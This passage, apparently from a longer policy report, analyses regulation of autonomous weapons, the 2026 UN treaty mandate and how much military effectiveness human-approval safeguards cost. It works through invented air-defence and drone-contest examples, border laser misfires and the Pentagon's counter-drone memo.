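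The change of word matters because a mandate to negotiate would have committed states more clearly to reaching an agreement. But the new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair because states will now write a text, but one government can still keep it from becoming law.

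### What the governments want, and why

Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, so support had apparently grown, though the two positions are not quite the same. Austria, one of the most active of these states, argued at the UN meeting in September that the technology is spreading too fast for more years of discussion, and that the law will weaken if every country interprets it in its own way. It wanted a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

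The United States opposed a mandate for binding rules. In 2021, its delegation had proposed a non-binding code of conduct, arguing that existing law already applies to these weapons. The new targeting doctrine suggests that the United States also has a military reason, since it expects to need completely autonomous systems and a treaty might forbid them.

Russia also says that existing law is enough and sees no convincing argument for restricting the weapons in advance. It told the UN meeting that the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Better precision might spare civilians, but CSIS reports that Russia kept developing its V2U drone despite civilian casualties, so the argument needs evidence from actual use. Russia also has an interest in keeping weapons that it is probably already using in Ukraine.

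China and Britain took a middle position in September. China supported continuing to develop rules and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Britain wanted to preserve the consensus and keep the talks within the convention, where legal, military and technical experts take part.

The Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its main reason is that the user may not know exactly what the weapon will attack, or when and where, which makes it hard to protect civilians as the law requires. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that the UN human rights office is concerned that nobody may be accountable for a machine's mistake, and that armed groups and criminals may obtain weapons that target people.

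The argument about unpredictability is the most relevant to interaction. A patrol boat may be predictable in tests but become unpredictable when it meets a boat whose reply rule nobody on the patrol boat's side knows. A treaty that relied only on test results would allow the patrol boat. The experts' draft refers to effects "in the circumstances of their use", and a lawyer could argue that a nearby rival machine is one of those circumstances.

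### How much a treaty on the law of war could do

The law of war is poorly suited to preventing escalation. It protects civilians, wounded soldiers and others from the effects of fighting, and it requires attackers to weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage. When two crewless boats shoot at each other in empty water, no civilian is in danger, so each shot may be lawful even if the exchange leads to a war.

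The law of war also applies mainly once an armed conflict exists, but the boats meet in peacetime. Many lawyers think it starts to apply at the first exchange of fire between two states, which is too late to prevent that exchange. Other rules, above all the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, govern whether a state may shoot at all, but the convention does not cover them. The experts' draft partly avoids the problem by requiring states to consider its rules when they design and develop weapons. A limit on engagements would then be in A's software before the boat left port.

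The experts could use their two years to make such limits more useful against a runaway exchange. They could cap the rate of fire as well as the number of engagements, count a whole group's attacks together, and require tests against a simulated opponent built by another team. None of these changes would need a new treaty process. They would be hard to verify, like any rule about software, but states could adopt them first as voluntary standards. The United States and China could discuss a suspected breach through the incident channel they announced in September.

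States that want stricter rules could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Groups of states did this to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Russia already calls discussion of autonomous weapons in other forums counterproductive. A treaty without the major military powers would not cover many of the autonomous weapons most likely to encounter each other.

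Such a treaty could still limit some encounters. If B's boats only return fire, a cap on how much A's boats can fire also limits how much B's boats fire, even if B's government has not signed. But A's government alone would have to accept the military disadvantage of the cap.

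## How much military effectiveness do the safeguards cost?

The military cost of a safeguard depends heavily on how many of the objects approaching a weapon are hostile. In an invented example, an automatic air defence stops 95% of hostile objects and fires on 2% of harmless ones. If a person has to confirm each target, the defence stops only 80% of hostile objects, because some arrive before anybody has answered, but it fires on only 0.2% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 objects, the results are:

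| | Peacetime: 1 hostile, 999 harmless | War: 900 hostile, 100 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects that get through, automatic | 0.05 | 45 |
| Hostile objects that get through, human check | 0.2 | 180 |
| Harmless objects fired on, automatic | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless objects fired on, human check | 2 | 0.2 |

With the same crew and machine, the check's effect depends on the traffic. In peacetime, it lets through 0.15 more hostile objects and prevents about 18 wrongful shots, whereas in war it lets through 135 more and prevents about two.

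A commander also has to decide how bad each error is. The check is worth having if:

harmless objects × 0.018 × harm of a wrongful shot > hostile objects × 0.15 × harm of a missed attack

If a wrongful shot and a missed attack are equally bad, the check does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 11% of the objects are hostile. Near an airline route, a wrongful shot might be ten times worse than a missed attack, which raises the threshold to about 55%. If one missile could sink a crewed ship, a missed attack might be ten times worse than a wrongful shot, which lowers the threshold to about 1.2%.

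Wrongful shots also use up ammunition. In the peacetime case, the automatic defence would fire at about 20 harmless objects, enough to empty a ship that carries 20 interceptors. This is a serious problem in 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has lost between half and two thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to news that appeared beside Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF's Roles*.

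### Changing modes in a crisis

The example supports weapons whose mode changes with the phase of a conflict. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* goes further and argues that authority should move between human control in the loop, on the loop and "near the loop". Location also matters. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* that some options suited to a battlefield do not suit the American homeland.

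In a crisis, a commander may not know whether conditions are closer to peace or war. Suppose between 20 and 200 of the next 1,000 objects will be hostile. With 20, the check lets through three more hostile objects and prevents about 18 wrongful shots. With 200, it lets through 30 more and prevents about 14. If the two errors are equally bad, the check is worth using with 20 hostile objects but not with 200, and the commander learns the true number only afterwards. Both errors are also more serious than usual in a crisis, because a wrongful shot could start the war and a missed attack could decide its first day.

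Switching to automatic fire too late or too early does harm. If a surprise raid of 50 missiles arrives while the crew is still checking each target, ten get through instead of two or three. If the crew switches to automatic a day too early and 1,000 mostly harmless objects pass that day, the defence fires about 18 more wrongful shots. The seven or eight extra missile hits may well do more damage than the 18 wrongful shots if those shots destroy only drones, but not if one of them hits an airliner.

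A commander can make the choice less stark by switching only part of the defence to automatic fire. Few harmless objects fly low, fast and straight at a warship, so firing automatically only at objects that do causes few wrongful shots. People continue to check everything else.

### Mistaken shots on the Texas border

In late February 2026, the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a drone that seemed to be a threat. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the border agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight, and that the same laser system had recently targeted a party balloon that someone mistook for a cartel drone.

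Neither account describes the laser as autonomous, so people presumably made both mistakes. The case still shows what peacetime drone traffic looks like. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 1,600 feet of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or about 150 a day. Cartels used some of them to carry drugs or watch patrols, which is a problem for the police but rarely requires anyone to fire within seconds.

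The harm from a wrongful shot can also extend beyond the object it destroys. After the February incident, the aviation regulator closed more airspace around Fort Hancock. Two weeks earlier, the border agency had used an anti-drone laser without coordinating with the regulator, which then closed the airspace around El Paso for a few hours, causing flight cancellations.

A shared flight schedule might have saved the border agency's drone without delaying a shot at a real intruder. In a November memorandum, federal agencies agreed to work together against unauthorized drones while protecting civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The memorandum will help only if it leads the agencies to tell each other where their aircraft are.

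There is also some evidence of benefits. *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, from CBS News, cites military officials who said that a laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75%. Smugglers may have stopped flying or moved elsewhere, and two weeks is too short to tell. The officials' figures also omit how many harmless objects the crews tracked and correctly left alone, so they do not give an error rate.

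### What each safeguard costs

The human check is one of the more expensive safeguards in combat. Others cost little speed but take away reach, need money or give the enemy something to exploit:

| Safeguard | Speed | Reach or firepower | Money | What an enemy can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | Seconds to minutes | Fewer attacks at once | Operators and training | Jamming, or too many targets to check |
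| Area and time limits | None | Nothing outside the limits | Little | Waiting just outside |
| Cap on shots | None below the cap | Less fire in a heavy raid | Little | Cheap decoys |
| Return home when the link fails | None | Lost missions | Little | Jamming |
| Runtime monitor | Almost none | A margin near each limit | Development and proof | False position signals |
| IFF and safe return corridors | A few seconds | Gaps in the defence | Transponders and codes | Flying down a corridor |
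| Agreed distance from rival boats | None | Less room to manoeuvre | Little | Crowding a boat out |
| Tests with several machines | None in combat, but later fielding | None | Ranges and simulators | Nothing, if results stay secret |
| Records of each attack | None | None | Storage and encryption | Secrets, if it captures them |

Of the safeguards, keeping records reduces military effectiveness the least, because the computer writes them while the weapon works. A tested fail-safe state reduces it almost as little. Every weapon does something when its link fails, and testing that response costs money before the war but doesn't delay any shot during it. Whether the weapon should return or carry on is a separate choice that affects effectiveness more.

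An area limit barely reduces a weapon's effectiveness if the weapon has no task outside the area, but it can greatly weaken a defence that has to stop at its own fence. Smith (2026), *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, reports that guidance from December 2025 removed a restriction that had limited the defence of the Pentagon's American bases to their boundaries. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 25 seconds to get from the fence to a building 500 metres inside it. If the crew may act when the drone is still two kilometres from the building, they have 100 seconds, which is enough for a person to check the target. Relaxing the area limit can therefore make human checks possible, although the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* presents the change mainly as giving commanders more discretion.

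Some safeguards make a force more effective. The most direct gain is fewer friendly losses, since an aircraft that its own side's air defences do not shoot down can fly again. A runtime monitor can also speed up development, as it did for the X-62A's AI agents.

Commanders' trust may matter more than either. In the wartime example, the automatic defence stops 95% of hostile objects while it is switched on. If commanders distrust it and leave it off 30% of the time, with nothing in its place, it stops about 67%. The version with a human check stops 80% if it is always on, so the automatic version stops more only if it is on for more than about 84% of the attack. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot batteries in 2003 reflected a similar loss of trust.

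Horowitz calls this a "trust gap", in which people trust a technology less than its performance justifies. He cites surveys in which soldiers on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft to support from drones, even when their capabilities were identical. He also warns that early accidents can turn an organisation against a whole technology. This gives militaries a good reason to adopt safeguards that prevent such accidents, even when each accident is small compared with the losses of a war. But distrust can outlast the faults that caused it. The Union Army was slow to adopt modern rifles in the American Civil War because its generals preferred familiar weapons, and extra safeguards would not have changed that preference.

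### When one side's restraint is punished

The usual argument against restraint is that a rival will not copy it. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, contends that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States, and that a process runs at human speed as long as a person takes the decision. An invented contest between two forces with 100 drones each shows why this could push both sides to automate. The numbers are each side's losses:

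| | B requires approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A requires approval | A 10, B 10 | A 40, B 5 |
| A drops approval | A 5, B 40 | A 25, B 25 |

Each side loses fewer drones by dropping approval, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and lose 25 drones each, when they would have lost ten each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to keep approval would help both sides, but neither could easily check whether the other had changed its software.

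The table assumes that the faster weapons mostly hit the right targets. If instead any force that drops approval loses another 20 drones to friendly fire and enemy decoys, A should keep approval whatever B does. Dropping it would raise A's losses from ten drones to 25 if B keeps approval, and from 40 to 45 if B drops it. So keeping approval puts a force at a disadvantage only if automation gains more from speed than it loses through mistakes. Horowitz's point that armed forces want systems that work applies here, because a navy has its own reasons to reject a weapon that wastes its fleet. Still, a commander can see the enemy's speed at once but may need months of fighting to learn the rate of mistakes.

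A cap on return fire produces a different contest, because in the toy model a cap on one side limits both. Suppose two rival navies face a 5% chance each year that their crewless boats start an accidental exchange. Each navy loses 20 boats in the exchange if neither has a cap, and two if either does. The cap then saves navy A an average of 0.9 boats a year. If the cap makes A lose three more boats in a deliberate attack, and such an attack also has a 5% chance each year, those extra losses average 0.15 boats a year, so A gains by installing a cap even if B doesn't install one.

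A would do slightly better still if B installed the cap and A did not, so each navy might wait for the other to go first. An agreement could end the waiting, and neither side would have a strong reason to cheat, because each would want to keep its own cap even if the other had secretly removed theirs. That makes the cap a better subject for negotiation than requiring human approval.

The cap is no longer worthwhile for A if it puts the chance of a deliberate attack above 30% a year. In a crisis, each side's fear that the other will strike first can push the estimate above that threshold. This fear also helps explain why some states are more willing than others to accept limits. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers will take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. He thinks insecure powers such as North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more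 tempted by automation and less willing to sign agreements on human control.

He writes about nuclear forces and calls the prediction an empirical question, but the reasoning applies fairly well to a small navy that could lose most of its boats in the first hour. Such a navy rates the danger higher and has fewer ships to spare, so a limit that a large navy can easily accept may look reckless to it. Larger navies would then be the natural ones to accept the limit first.

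Horowitz also thinks states could share methods that make weapons safer without making them more capable. His model is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. A rival that installs a better lock makes everybody safer. But Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be. A better test for friendly fire, if shared, would probably make the rival's weapons more capable as well as safer.

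### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

American policy has recently put more weight on the risks of delay. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely what software does matches what its users want. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials must remove.

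This rule may be sensible for office software, where a bad answer usually wastes an hour's work, but the peacetime example shows that it cannot hold for weapons in every situation. According to Horowitz, the risk is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to field an algorithm that still has serious safety problems, and an order to adopt AI faster makes this more likely. However, the strategy also funds simulations and trials of fighting "with and against" AI, which could test how opposing machines interact.

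Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone weapons in a memo dated 28 September. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo, which the Pentagon published on 2 October, requires officials who approve such weapons to treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that commanders should weigh this risk alongside the risk of using the weapon, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

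Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of getting the information they need. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the person who made it notifies Hegseth's office. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rules on operational use stay the same and the memo authorises no compromise of safety. The memo therefore shortens the wait for a weapon without removing the person who approves a shot.

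Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The correction is administrative. It removes references to a particular deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead. Vincent writes that officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base that waits six months for a working defence is undefended during that time, and the official who caused the wait would otherwise never have to account for it. But the published summaries describe a signed explanation only for a refusal. An official who wants to avoid trouble may then approve a doubtful weapon, since approval requires less paperwork and any accident will come later.

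Reusing earlier reviews has a similar drawback. The memo stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If each review has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault, a single shared review would miss it 20% of the time, while three independent reviews would all miss it less than 1% of the time. The actual difference is smaller because three teams with the same test data would often miss the same fault. As with the senior review, officials might not regard connecting two approved weapons as a material change.

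### The case that speed is overvalued

Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, describes a crew looking at a screen full of possible targets while its aircraft run low on fuel. When the AI highlights one building, the crew's decision narrows to that building. He worries that fast software replaces a commander's judgement, and that a force gains nothing by attacking the wrong building faster. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) also warns, "Speed absent judgment creates strategic risk," although the same issue calls for rapid integration of AI.

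The value of a faster decision also depends on how long everything else takes. If a force needs 20 minutes to plan a strike, two to approve it and 18 for the missile to reach its target, removing the approval saves 5% of the time. When a ship is defending itself against a fast missile, approval can take up most of the time its crew has to respond. Arguments from missile defence therefore do not justify removing human approval from slower attacks.

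Faster machines can give people more time to make decisions. Horowitz notes that an algorithm that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders longer to think. On a ship, software that confirms a radar track five seconds earlier gives the crew five more seconds to check it. An armed force can use the extra time to be more cautious, although competition between states will tempt it to make more attacks instead.

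Others argue that people add little once events move fast enough. War Room (2024), a publication of the US Army War College, predicts that machine speed will cancel out humans' modest advantages in decision-making, as people under pressure start to bundle decisions. If that is right, a rushed check is worth less than the invented example assumes. Suppose it leaves wrongful shots at 1% of harmless objects instead of 0.2%. In peacetime, it prevents about ten wrongful shots instead of 18, which still easily justifies letting through 0.15 more hostile objects. In war, it prevents one wrongful shot and lets through 135 more hostile objects. The argument is therefore convincing for heavy raids but weak for ordinary days, when crews are seldom rushed.

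There is little measured data to support either speed or caution. The strongest figure for speed is the gain in output per person with the Maven targeting tool, but it measures labour saved, not whether the attacks were better. The border officials' 75% is a before-and-after comparison over a few days. The main figures for caution are the Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003, which comes from very few engagements, and the West Point cadets' resistance to wrong AI advice, which was measured when they were not defending anything.

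None of these figures compares the same defence with and without a human check against the same raid. The invented example depends on two such comparisons, in which the check reduces the share of hostile objects stopped from 95% to 80% and the share of harmless objects fired on from 2% to 0.2%. If the check reduced the share of hostile objects stopped by only three percentage points instead of 15, an extra 27 hostile objects would get through in the wartime case instead of 135. Armed forces may have measured this in their own exercises, but they have not published the results.
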